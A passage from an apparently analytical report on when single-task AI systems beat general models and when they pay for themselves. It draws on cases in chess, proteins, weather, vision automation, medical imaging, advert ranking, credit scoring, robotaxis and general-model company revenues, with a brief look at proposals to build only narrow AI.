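GPT-5.6 Sol explained chess better than QUEEN, scoring 3.61 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly compared with QUEEN's 2.76, although Sol was also the judge. QUEEN was better at tactical puzzles. It avoided a mistake on the first move 91.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for Sol, but its lead on whole sequences of moves was only 3.7 percentage points. A general model may therefore be the better teacher, though an engine is the better choice for finding the best move.

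### Proteins and weather

AlphaFold 2 is the usual example of a specialist system that changed its field. It predicts the position of each atom in a protein from the protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins. In 2020 it entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. According to its developers' 2021 paper in *Nature*, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

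However, the other leading entrants were also specialised, so the result shows that DeepMind had built a much better specialised system. It doesn't measure what an equally well-funded general model could have done, so it only indirectly supports the claim about proteins and laundry.

In weather forecasting, the systems compared are also both specialised. Traditional models divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics for each cell. DeepMind's GraphCast instead learned from 39 years of weather records. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this to forecast ten days. Its developers reported in *Science* in 2023 that it was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead.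 GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip.

GraphCast makes a single forecast, and it tends to blur details that are hard to predict because its training penalised large errors. DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024, produces a range of possible forecasts. It beat the European centre's ensemble of forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. Both programs still depend on physics, since they learned from records that scientists had reconstructed with a physics-based model, and they need a similar estimate of today's weather as a starting point.

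A text model would struggle to produce forecasts in GraphCast's format. GraphCast represents one state of the atmosphere with 227 values at each of about a million grid points, or roughly 236 million numbers. A language model that wrote them out one at a time would need hundreds of millions of steps for every six hours of forecast. The designers of a general model could add an input and output for weather grids, but they would also have to train it on weather records, and for this purpose it would start to resemble GraphCast.

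### Running costs

A less accurate specialist can still be the better choice if it is cheap enough to run. MedGemma's smallest version has 4 billion weights, and its developers report that it uses one five-hundredth of the computation of the most compute-intensive model in their comparison.

Simple arithmetic shows how such a gap can arise. A language model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes. Suppose a company wants to sort customer messages of 300 tokens each by topic:

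| Model | Tokens processed per message | Operations per message |
|---|---|---|
| Small, fine-tuned, 4 billion weights | 300 | 2.4 trillion |
| Large, 400 billion weights in use | 300 | 240 trillion |
| The same, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning | 1,300 | 1,040 trillion |

The large model needs 100 times as much computation if it answers at once and about 430 times as much if it reasons first. These sizes are hypothetical, and prices aren't exactly proportional to computation, because a busy provider uses its chips more efficiently than a company with a few messages an hour. In a 2025 position paper on agents, researchers at Nvidia similarly estimated that running a model with 7 billion weights costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. They argued that small models are good enough for many of the repetitive steps in an agent's work.

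All of this saving comes from the model's size. A general model with 4 billion weights costs the same to run as a medical one of that size. Specialising matters because it can make the small model accurate enough to use. In 2024 Martin Bucher and Marco Martini found that small fine-tuned models were better than GPT-4 at sorting texts by sentiment, emotion or political position. They gave GPT-4 instructions but no examples, and general models have improved since, so the result may not hold for current ones. Still, it suggests that a large model's extra knowledge helps little with a narrow classification task.

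*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking this much further, by replacing one giant model with many small ones, each an expert in its own field, and another program that passes each question to the right expert. The paper argues that answering queries has overtaken training as the main use of energy, and that models which reason at length have increased the energy used. To train an expert, its developers would first write down the field's concepts and relationships in an explicit form, such as a knowledge graph, and then generate exercises from it.

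The energy argument is sound when a small expert model can do the job. The claim about quality is less secure. It is that large language models reason deeply only in areas like mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out precise abstractions. But specialised theorem provers are also cited as successes, and general models have since matched or overtaken them at the mathematical olympiad. The program that directs the questions must also understand each one well enough to know which expert should answer it, which can be difficult. For example, a patient's question about whether a drug is safe with alcohol during a long flight could belong to several experts.

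### Which tasks favour which kind of system

The results suggest a rough pattern, but there are few cases, and hardly any of the comparisons controlled for the models' age or budget.

| Feature of the task | More likely winner | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People do it in text or code, with many examples to learn from | general model | programming contests, olympiad proofs |
| The data have their own format | specialist | protein structures, weather grids |
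| It needs fast, exact search through many possibilities | specialist | chess |
| It is one simple decision, repeated very often | small fine-tuned model | sorting messages |
| The answer must arrive almost at once | small model | checking a card payment |

The last row comes from the arithmetic on operations, not from a head-to-head test. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can't answer in a hundredth of a second.

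Medicine offers some support for the distinction between text and other data, since general models did well on written medical questions in 2025 and a specialised medical system did well on images. Whether a task requires search is a less reliable guide to which kind of system will do better. Programming contests, like chess, require a solver to consider many possibilities, but o3 could write a program to do the searching. A general model that can run code could do the same in chess, and would do better still by running Stockfish.

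In that case, asking which system wins makes little sense, because the general model would interpret the request and explain the answer, and the specialist would find the move. QUEEN already works somewhat like this. Goldfeder and colleagues also favour combining specialists into larger systems, with engineers designing how they work together.

Many of the specialists in these comparisons are not strictly single-task systems. OpenAI made o1-ioi from o1, Google made MedGemma from Gemma, and QUEEN's language half was a general model before it was trained on chess. Their developers started with models that had already been trained at great expense and added a little training of their own, so comparing a small specialist budget with a large general one can mislead. Whenever a better general model comes out, the developers have to specialise again or their system falls behind, as o1-ioi did. Stockfish,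 AlphaFold and GraphCast owe less to general-purpose models and have so far been less at risk of being overtaken by them.

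## When a single-task system covers its cost

A single-task system can beat every general model at its task and still lose money if too few people need the task done. Step 3 of the argument, that single-task systems earn little, is therefore separate from any claim about performance. It is also ambiguous, because "earn" can refer to revenue, which is what customers pay, or to profit, which is what remains after costs. A system with small revenue can still make a profit if it was cheap to build. Both measures differ from social value, which is the benefit to everyone, including users who would have paid more than the price, minus the cost of providing the system.

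### The condition, with invented figures

A seller makes a margin on each use of a system, meaning the price minus the cost of running it once. The system is worth building, from the seller's point of view, if

margin per use × uses per year × years > fixed cost + yearly upkeep × years

A single-task system can meet this condition if people use it often enough, because the condition does not include the number of tasks.

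Suppose, with invented figures, that a single-task system costs $2 million to build and $0.3 million a year to maintain, and lasts five years. The total is $3.5 million, so the system has to earn $0.7 million a year to cover its cost. It would do so with seven million uses a year at a margin of ten cents each. This ignores the fact that money is worth less the later it arrives. Discounting at 5% a year would raise the requirement to about $0.74 million a year.

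Sellers don't usually capture all the value of what they sell. Suppose this one captures 10%, after running costs. A task worth $10 million a year to its users then brings in $1 million, which covers the system's cost of $0.7 million a year. A task worth $1 million brings in $0.1 million, so the seller loses $0.6 million a year. But building the second system would still make people as a whole $0.3 million a year better off, because users would get the full $1 million of benefit. A company that needed the system for its own use would keep that whole benefit, so it might well build it.

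Now suppose that a general-purpose model already exists and can do the task equally well after some adaptation.

| | Purpose-built system | Adapted general model |
|---|---|---|
| Building or adapting | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Upkeep over five years | $1.5 million | $50,000 |
| Needed each year to break even | $700,000 | $20,000 |
| Yearly value of the smallest task that pays | $7 million | $200,000 |

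The small task now makes a profit of $80,000 a year, not counting the cost of the general model. If the model cost $1 billion and lasts five years, recovering that cost would take $200 million a year, which is the whole profit from 2,500 such tasks.

A general model can be cheaper than purpose-built systems long before it is profitable. Over five years, purpose-built systems for 295 tasks would cost slightly more than the general model and its 295 adaptations. But if all those tasks were small, either choice would lose a great deal of money. The developer has to find many small tasks or a few hundred large ones to cover the general model's cost.

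### The MIT study

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied a condition of this kind to real jobs. From a US government database of occupations, they picked 420 tasks that computer vision might take over, such as checking trays for missing items. They surveyed people familiar with the jobs about how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated what a system that accurate would cost and compared this with the pay of the people doing the task.

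The study's example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a camera that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year. In the study's main estimate, a vision system costs $1,765,000 in engineering to set up and $242,840 a year to maintain for five years, plus data and computing. At the study's 5% discount rate, the engineering and maintenance alone cost about $631,000 a year, so a bakery would need roughly 220 bakers for the camera to pay for itself.

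Most firms are in the bakery's position. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming, and Svanberg and colleagues found that firms acting alone would save money by automating the tasks that make up 23% of that pay. A firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

If all firms in the economy shared one system for each task, the proportion worth automating would rise from 23% to 88%. Most of that increase comes from sharing within industries. The tasks are as narrow as before, but each system's fixed cost is spread over many more uses. This is the best evidence against blaming narrowness itself when single-task systems don't pay.

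Sharing a system among firms is harder than the arithmetic suggests. A system that detects broken bones in X-rays may not be able to detect cancer in ultrasound images, even though the database counts both as one task. Someone also has to persuade thousands of firms to buy the system, and firms may not want to hand over the images needed for training. Svanberg and colleagues simulated steady growth in the market for shared systems. At 20% a year, substantial automation happened within a decade, but at 5% it took several decades. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the team, predicts a first burst of automation where it already pays, then a slower phase that depends on new business models or much lower costs.

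The cost estimates are less certain than their precision implies. The engineering figure comes from a single demand-forecasting project that didn't involve images, and the researchers applied it to every task. For about 40% of the tasks they also had to extrapolate, because their cost data stopped at 95% accuracy and those tasks need more. But when they varied the assumptions one at a time, for example by cutting engineering costs to a fifth, the share of tasks worth automating never rose above 33%. Firms differ so much in size that costs have to fall by a large factor to make a modest number of additional tasks worth automating.

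The 23% figure also assumes that a firm fine-tunes an existing vision model, so building one from scratch would presumably pay even less often. In a "bare-bones" version, with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the system costs $165,000 to set up and $122,840 a year to maintain. Even then, only 49% of vision pay was worth automating. The bare-bones system needs to save about $159,000 a year to cover its cost, so the small $100,000 task in the invented example would still lose money. A good general model doesn't guarantee cheap adaptation, because the engineering can still be expensive.

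### Stopping short of full automation

The 2024 study assumed that a system replaces people at a task completely or not at all. In a follow-up, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let firms choose how accurate to make the system and keep people for whatever it can't settle. This matters because accuracy gets more expensive as it rises. The researchers fine-tuned a vision model under 80 different settings and used the results to estimate how much human work a system could replace:

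| Kind of decision | Small system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Two possible answers, such as "defect" or "no defect" | 80% | 91% |
| 500 possible answers, such as the species of an animal | 35% | 75% |

The larger system has 20 times as many weights as the small one and trains on four times as many images for five times as many steps. For a simple decision, the extra expense saves only another 11 percentage points of labour, so a firm may do better to buy the small system and keep a person for the hard cases.

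With this choice available, firms acting alone would automate work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for vision work, mostly by partial automation. This is surprisingly lower than the earlier 23%, since an extra option can't make automation less attractive. One likely reason is that the new model counts only the visual part of each task as a possible saving. For instance, a truck driver inspecting a vehicle also listens to the engine, and the model leaves that part out.

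Sharing has an even larger effect here than in the first study. The automated share reaches 96.7% when each industry group shares its systems and 99.6% when the whole economy does. In the economy-wide case, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percentage points, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome fits firms acting alone much better than it fits shared systems. The follow-up takes its engineering, data and computing costs from the 2024 study, so it isn't independent evidence about costs.

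### How general vision models have changed the costs

A firm can now send its images to a general-purpose model and pay for each one, with no training at all. Al-Hamadani (2025), in *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?*, compared this with training a detector to find 100 kinds of object. Most of the detector's fixed cost is for people to draw boxes around objects in training images:

100 kinds × 100 images × 3 boxes × $0.30 × 1.2 for checking and fees = $10,800

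Training adds $316 and hardware adds $500, bringing the total to $11,616. Running the detector costs about $0.00004 per image, while Google's Gemini Flash cost $0.00025. The detector therefore saves $0.00021 per image and pays for itself after about 55 million images, or roughly 150,000 a day for a year.

This threshold depends on the general model's price. Al-Hamadani reports that Gemini Flash cost $0.00125 per image a year earlier, and at that price the detector would have paid for itself after fewer than 10 million images. At GPT-4's price of one cent per image, the threshold was about 1.2 million images.

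The calculation also gives right and wrong answers the same value. The detector was correct 91.2% of the time on common objects and Gemini 68.5%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Suppose each image contains one object and each mistake costs the user a cent. The detector then pays for itself after about 4.7 million images rather than 55 million. If a mistake costs ten cents, about half a million images are enough. A factory could easily lose more than that on each faulty part it ships. But the detector can't find kinds of objects it wasn't trained on, while Gemini found about half of the new products in a separate test.

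Al-Hamadani's total includes just $300 for an engineer's time, while the engineering cost in the MIT study is almost 6,000 times as high. The $300 covers tuning a standard detector, whereas the MIT figure covers a complete system in daily use. A company that used Gemini would also need engineers to connect it to cameras and act on its answers. General models remove much of the cost of data and training, but probably much less of the cost of this engineering.

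The accuracy gap has since closed for some tasks. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks. On object detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1, compared with 78.4 for a specialised model. It was also better at tracing the outlines of objects. But it scored only 23.8 on microscope and pathology images, compared with 57.1 for the reference model, and 26.4 at locating objects in satellite images, compared with 75.5. General-purpose systems also vary a lot. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 31.1 on the same detection tests.

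When a general model falls short, adapting it can help. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that general models with a little extra training matched or came close to the best medical models at diagnosing disease from images. The adapted general models did slightly better on average, but the difference could be due to chance. A hospital that can get equal results by cheaply adapting a general model has no financial reason to pay for a medical model that cost much more to build.

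Svanberg and colleagues expected specialised vision models to remain in use for two reasons. The first was that progress in general models might slow as training costs rose, but Astra's results make that assumption look unsafe. The second, which has held up better, was that developers of general models may lack the data for some tasks. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted a system to identify replacement parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. The company had designed the parts itself, so the developer of a general model was unlikely to have enough pictures of them.

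### When generality pays

The parts manufacturer had data that nobody else had. More often a firm has too little data, which favours generality. Shakespeare left 154 sonnets, far too few to teach a network English, so anyone who wants a program that writes Shakespearean sonnets has to train it on a lot of other English first. Training on other languages likewise helps with translation into languages that have few written texts. Scarce data is only a reason to train broadly, though, and the finished program might still do nothing but write sonnets.

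Generality is also worth more to a firm that can't predict what it will need. The MIT study based its engineering estimate on a project that took six months. A firm that discovers a new need every month can't wait that long, and some of the needs will have disappeared before the system is ready. It may reasonably pay more for a general model that does each job slightly worse but is available immediately.

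Coordinating many separate systems adds to their cost. If one program reads invoices, another checks them against orders and a third writes to suppliers, somebody has to make sure each can use the output of the others. Ten programs may need up to 45 connections, one for each pair. A general model that does all ten jobs avoids most of this work. It is also easier to use, because people can describe a job in ordinary language instead of learning how to give each program instructions.

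The main argument for separate systems is that specialisation has its own gains. Growing economies divide work among more and more specialised workers, and cells in large animals specialise too. A specialised program may be better at its one job, or small enough to run cheaply. It is also easier to test. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* points out that developers normally run a fixed set of tests before releasing software, and that it is hard to decide what to test in a system that is supposed to do anything. But this is a harder problem for the developer of a general model, who has to answer for every use, than for a firm that uses the model for one job and needs to test it only on that job.

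The same essay argues that most companies use simple models because they don't need sophisticated ones, and that larger models bring diminishing returns. This is a good reason for most companies not to build a general model, but a weaker reason not to rent one, since a renter pays only for what it uses. But the essay also says that a small improvement in software may be worth an enormous investment despite diminishing returns, because the best product can earn vastly more than the second best. That could reward the best specialist in a large market as much as the developer of the best general model.

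None of these factors is decisive in every case. A firm has good reason to build a specialist if it has a single stable task, plenty of its own data and millions of uses a year, but not if it has hundreds of small, changing tasks.

### Proposals to build only narrow systems

These costs matter in the debate about AI safety. Some people think the world should get what it wants from AI through systems with limited scope, and avoid building a general system that acts on its own. Whether that could work depends partly on how much money companies would have to give up.

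The usual starting point is *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) by K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler described AI systems as products of research and development that provide services by performing tasks, and he objected to picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. Since research and development is a collection of tasks, he expected people to automate more and more of it, until AI could supply new services for almost any purpose.

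In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler calls the account "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so it is not simply a proposal to build narrow systems. He identifies general intelligence with the automated development of services. Each service could be narrow while the process that creates services was general. In this report's terms, Drexler expected machines to take over method transfer, which engineers now do by hand. If they did, the fixed cost of a new single-task system might fall from millions of dollars to very little. It would then be worth building systems for small tasks, without one general model to do them all, and much of the work of connecting the services might also be automated.

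In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, argues that people should not build systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at least until they know how to control them. He wants developers to build powerful tools instead, with one or two of these properties but not all three.

The standard objection is that companies won't stop at single-task systems, because more capable systems make more money. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which only inform or advise people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents, which act for themselves and learn from the results. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, adds that companies are already trying to build agents because customers want them.

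Gwern's objection is about autonomy more than generality. A Go program chooses its own moves but can only play Go, and a chatbot can cover many subjects without taking any action. Even if Gwern is right, a company could meet the demand for agents with narrow ones, such as a program that manages one building's cooling.

The cost condition illustrates the economic part of Gwern's claim. If a person paid $30 an hour spends one minute approving each action, approval costs 50 cents per use, which exceeds a ten-cent margin but hardly matters for a decision worth $500. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the pressure to remove people also depends on scale. A single firm often saves money by keeping someone to handle difficult cases, whereas a supplier to the whole economy can usually afford to make the system accurate enough to work without that person.

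Supporters of restrictions can reply that profit depends on the law. A government can tax a kind of system, make its developers pay for any harm it causes, or limit the computing power that goes into it. Aguirre proposes the last two. If the market will be regulated, supporters don't need to show that narrow systems would win in an unregulated one.

The size of the charge matters, however. In the invented example, the large task brings in $1 million a year, so the seller makes $980,000 with an adapted general model and $300,000 with a purpose-built system. The seller would prefer the purpose-built system only if a law added more than $680,000 a year to the cost of the general model. A charge of just over $80,000 a year would already make the general model unprofitable for the small task, and no purpose-built system would replace it because that would lose $600,000 a year. A flat charge between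 the two amounts would therefore stop sellers from serving small tasks without moving the large one to a purpose-built system. A charge that rose with the danger of each use might do better.

The MIT study is a further reason to doubt that modest charges would change much. Governments tax labour and machines differently, but Svanberg and colleagues judged that even a labour tax of 25% to 30% would have a rather small effect on which tasks firms automate. They thought data-sharing rules could speed up or hold back shared systems, which matter far more in their model.

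A ban or a limit on computing power would not depend on general agents being unprofitable, but it would have to be enforced against people who wanted to break it. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that restricting agents while encouraging language models that serve as tools is unlikely to work, because researchers love making things and will build agents anyway. If that is right, making general agents unprofitable would remove only one of the reasons for building them.

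## What single-task systems have earned

Some single-task systems have earned fortunes and others almost nothing. Step 3 of the argument, that such systems earn little, is true of game-playing programs and most medical imaging products, but it seems false of advertising systems.

### Games and a quiz show

Game-playing programs have earned almost nothing directly. Deep Blue won $700,000 in its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, and IBM never sold it as a chess program. AlphaGo won $1 million for beating Lee Sedol, and DeepMind gave the money to charity. The chess engine Stockfish is free, so hardly anyone needs to pay for a rival.

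Some companies do earn money from products that include such programs. Chess.com sells subscriptions that include computer analysis of members' games, and Sony put its racing program, GT Sophy, into the PlayStation game Gran Turismo 7. But customers are paying for the whole website or game, and neither company says how much less they would pay without the AI.

Watson, which IBM built to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was a much more expensive disappointment. It beat two former champions in February 2011, and IBM then tried to sell the technology to hospitals. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, wanted a version that would recommend treatments. According to a University of Texas audit, the centre spent about $62 million on the project, then stopped it before doctors had used the program in routine care. The hospital had meanwhile switched to new patient-record software, and nobody had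 connected the program to it. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported, citing internal IBM documents, that a related product called Watson for Oncology had been trained on invented patients instead of real ones and had sometimes given unsafe advice.

IBM also spent about $4 billion on companies that owned health data and software. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed people, reported that the Watson Health division had revenue of about $1 billion a year and made no profit. IBM agreed in January 2022 to sell most of the division's data and software to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Neither company disclosed the price, but Bloomberg reported that it was more than $1 billion.

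Watson is weak evidence for step 3, though people often cite it as proof that narrow AI doesn't pay. Hospitals spend a lot on cancer care, and several were willing to pay for help. IBM struggled because a system designed for quiz questions did not become good at choosing treatments, which is closer to step 1. The $1 billion is not evidence of success either, since much of it presumably came from the companies IBM had bought.

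### Why imaging products that detect one thing sell poorly

By July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Few earn much money from insurers. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Wu, Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes specific to medical AI. Only two uses had more than 10,000 claims. Assessing coronary artery disease had about 67,000, and diagnosing diabetic eye disease about 15,000.

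These figures understate how much hospitals use AI. Only 16 AI procedures had their own billing codes, and hospitals can also buy software from their general budgets. The number of authorised devices is not a good measure of demand either, because most developers only have to show that their device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale.

Still, a product that looks for one finding is hard to sell, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 chest scans a year and the finding appears in 1% of them, or 200 scans. Radiologists miss 20 of these, and the software catches half of those, so it finds ten extra cases a year. At $5 a scan, the hospital pays $100,000 a year, or $10,000 for each extra case. If the software also wrongly flags 5% of the other 19,800 scans, radiologists have 990 false alarms to check.

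The hospital saves no time in return, because a radiologist still has to examine the whole scan for everything else. It usually earns nothing extra, since insurers tend to pay the same for a scan whether or not software has analyzed it. Each product also needs its own contract, security review and connection to the hospital's image archive, so a hospital that buys software for twenty findings from twenty companies has to do that work twenty times.

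HeartFlow, the company behind most of the coronary claims, avoided these problems. Its software uses a scan of the heart to calculate how much a narrowed artery reduces blood flow, which can spare the patient an invasive test. HeartFlow's revenue was about $126 million in 2024, although it lost $96 million. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, pays hospitals about $1,000 each time they use the software. It pays about $45 for the eye test. At those prices, the coronary claims that Wu and colleagues found would be worth about $67 million and the eye claims about $0.7 million. The comparison is rough because private insurers pay different amounts, but it suggests that the coronary software brings in about a hundred times as much as the eye test, even though each answers a single medical question.

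Some companies have responded by making their products broader. Annalise.ai, an Australian company, sells a system that looks for 124 findings on a chest X-ray, though American regulators have cleared only some of them. A hospital can then check for many findings by installing one product.

### Advert ranking

Advertising is the largest business that depends on narrow prediction. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, made $82.0 billion of its $127.6 billion revenue from adverts, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the same quarter, and ABC Color's *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) notes that nearly all of it came from advertising.

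Every time someone opens a page, the company has to choose which adverts to show. Advertisers often pay only when someone clicks, so the most valuable advert is not always the one with the highest bid. The company needs to predict how likely this person is to click on each one. Suppose two advertisers want the same space:

| Advert | Bid per click | True chance of a click | Expected revenue per showing |
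|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 1% | 2.0 cents |
| B | $0.50 | 5% | 2.5 cents |

The company should show B. But if its model estimates the chance of a click on B at 3%, the company will value B at 1.5 cents and show A instead, losing half a cent, a fifth of the possible revenue. Real auctions are more complicated, since the winner usually pays less than its bid and the company also considers the advert's quality. But losing half a cent matters a great deal to a company that makes this choice billions of times a day.

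Only part of this revenue can be credited to the models. Meta had 3.64 billion daily users in September 2026, and advertisers would pay to reach them even if Meta chose adverts by a crude rule. Meta's revenue grew by 26% in a year because it showed 10% more adverts and charged 14% more for each (1.10 × 1.14 ≈ 1.25). Better predictions can raise the price of an advert, but so can more competition among advertisers. At Google, paid clicks rose by 8% and the cost of each click by 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The extra clicks could come from better matching or from more searches.

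Meta makes narrower claims. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that the company said its advert models and its AI-driven understanding of users contributed to an 8.3% increase in clicks on Facebook adverts. Meta also claimed a 15.7% increase in conversions, which are purchases and other actions that advertisers want. "Contributed to" could mean most of the increase or a small part of it. Meta gave no separate figure for revenue from AI and no direct measure of the return on its investment.

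A company can measure the effect of a new model by keeping a random group of users on the old one and comparing the two groups. This comparison can overstate the company's gain when an advertiser has a fixed budget, because if the new model spends more of that budget on one group, less is left for the other. It also measures only the latest improvement. To measure the total value of ranking, a company would have to show some people adverts chosen by a very simple rule, and neither Meta nor Google publishes such a result.

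Even if better ranking accounted for only 1% of Meta's revenue, that would be about $650 million a quarter.

Netflix's recommendations rank films much as these systems rank adverts. *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), by Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, then executives at the company, estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year, mainly because fewer subscribers cancelled. That was a large sum relative to Netflix's 2015 revenue of about $6.8 billion, but outsiders could not check the company's calculation.

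### Fraud detection and credit scores

Fraud detection mostly makes money by preventing losses. Visa said it blocked $40 billion of attempted fraud in the year to September 2023. That figure is not revenue, and it includes some payments that simpler rules would also have stopped. It also leaves out the cost of refusing genuine customers by mistake.

The sums are large because so much money passes through these systems. Businesses processed $1.4 trillion of payments through Stripe, an online payments company, in 2024. If a better model prevented one more cent of fraud for every $100, it would save $140 million a year. But Stripe, its customers and their banks would share those savings. Stripe includes basic fraud screening in its standard payment fee, so outsiders can't tell how much of that fee is due to the model.

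Riskified, an Israeli company, is a clearer example because it sells the prediction itself. It tells online shops whether to accept an order, and repays the shop if an order it approved turns out to be fraudulent. Its revenue of about $328 million in 2024 shows there is a market for this one decision, but it still lost about $35 million that year.

Credit scoring has been far more profitable. FICO sells the score that most American lenders use, a number between 300 and 850 that reflects how likely a borrower is to fall at least 90 days behind on a payment in the next two years. The method is simple by modern standards, and its output is very narrow. FICO's scores division had revenue of about $1.17 billion in the year to September 2025, and most of that was operating profit.

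The quality of the predictions explains only part of this. For decades Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, required lenders to use FICO scores. FICO was able to raise its prices steeply because lenders had little choice. In July 2025 the regulator announced that lenders could use a competitor, VantageScore, instead. If FICO's revenue falls as a result, the size of the drop would indicate how much revenue depended on the old rule.

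### Robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has many customers but seems far from covering its costs. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. At the 2026 rate, Waymo would provide about 26 million rides a year. Uber's customers made more than 11 billion trips in 2024, including deliveries, so Waymo still has a tiny share of the market.

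Alphabet does not publish Waymo's results separately but includes them in a division called Other Bets, which also sells internet services. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's revenue therefore can't have been more than $372 million, which is less than Meta would earn from the hypothetical 1% improvement in ranking. The division lost $1.43 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, so its loss has grown along with Waymo's service.

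Investors are paying for the expansion. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed $5 billion in October. *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the loan's interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That premium alone costs about $260 million a year. The valuation is evidence that investors expect driverless taxis to earn a lot eventually, but not that they already do.

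Data from California's regulator suggest that Waymo spends some of its money on driving empty cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the company provided 1,528,823 rides in the state in September 2026, but its cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles that quarter, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or may be moving cars into new areas. Remote staff also helped the cars about four times per 100 rides, an example of the partial automation that Li and colleagues describe.

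Unusual situations can also cut into revenue. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, after incidents that included three of them driving into a construction zone. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in every market. An earlier pause gives some idea of the effect on ridership. Waymo's cars stayed off the freeways for more than two months until the end of July, and access then returned gradually. Hubbard calculates that Waymo averaged about 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August and about 357,000 in September, though freeway access may not explain all of the difference.

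### Speech, images and music

Systems that generate a single medium are borderline cases of single-task AI. A speech generator produces only speech, but its customers may use it for audiobooks, advertisements or telephone calls. ElevenLabs, the best-known speech company, said that its annual recurring revenue had passed $330 million by the end of 2025. This measure projects current revenue over a year, so it can be much higher than what a growing company has actually received. Suno, which generates songs, gave a figure of $200 million in November 2025.

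These businesses may be less secure than their growth suggests. Google and OpenAI offer speech and images as part of their general products, and a customer who already pays for one of those may not want a second subscription. Suno also faces costs over the songs it used for training. The major record companies sued it over them in 2024, and although Warner Music settled in November 2025, the agreement committed Suno to licensed models.

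### The revenue of general-model companies

For comparison, Anthropic sells access to general-purpose models, and its accounts are now public because it has applied to sell shares on the stock market. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists the company's own figures:

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion |
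| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because investors valued the company more highly. The operating loss is a better guide to the business. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, citing Bloomberg rather than the filing.

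OpenAI's revenue is less certain. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion.

If the Bloomberg figure is right, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about a quarter of Meta's. Most of Meta's revenue may have little to do with its models, so advert models don't necessarily earn four times as much as Claude. Ranking would have to account for roughly 11% of Meta and Alphabet's combined advert revenue to match Anthropic's revenue. Nobody knows whether it does, but the figure isn't absurd. Anthropic is growing much faster, so the comparison may soon be out of date.

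Meta is investing in both kinds of AI, and the narrower work has paid first. It is spending heavily on general-purpose models, but told shareholders that those investments "will take longer to generate returns than those in our core business".

### When small models merge

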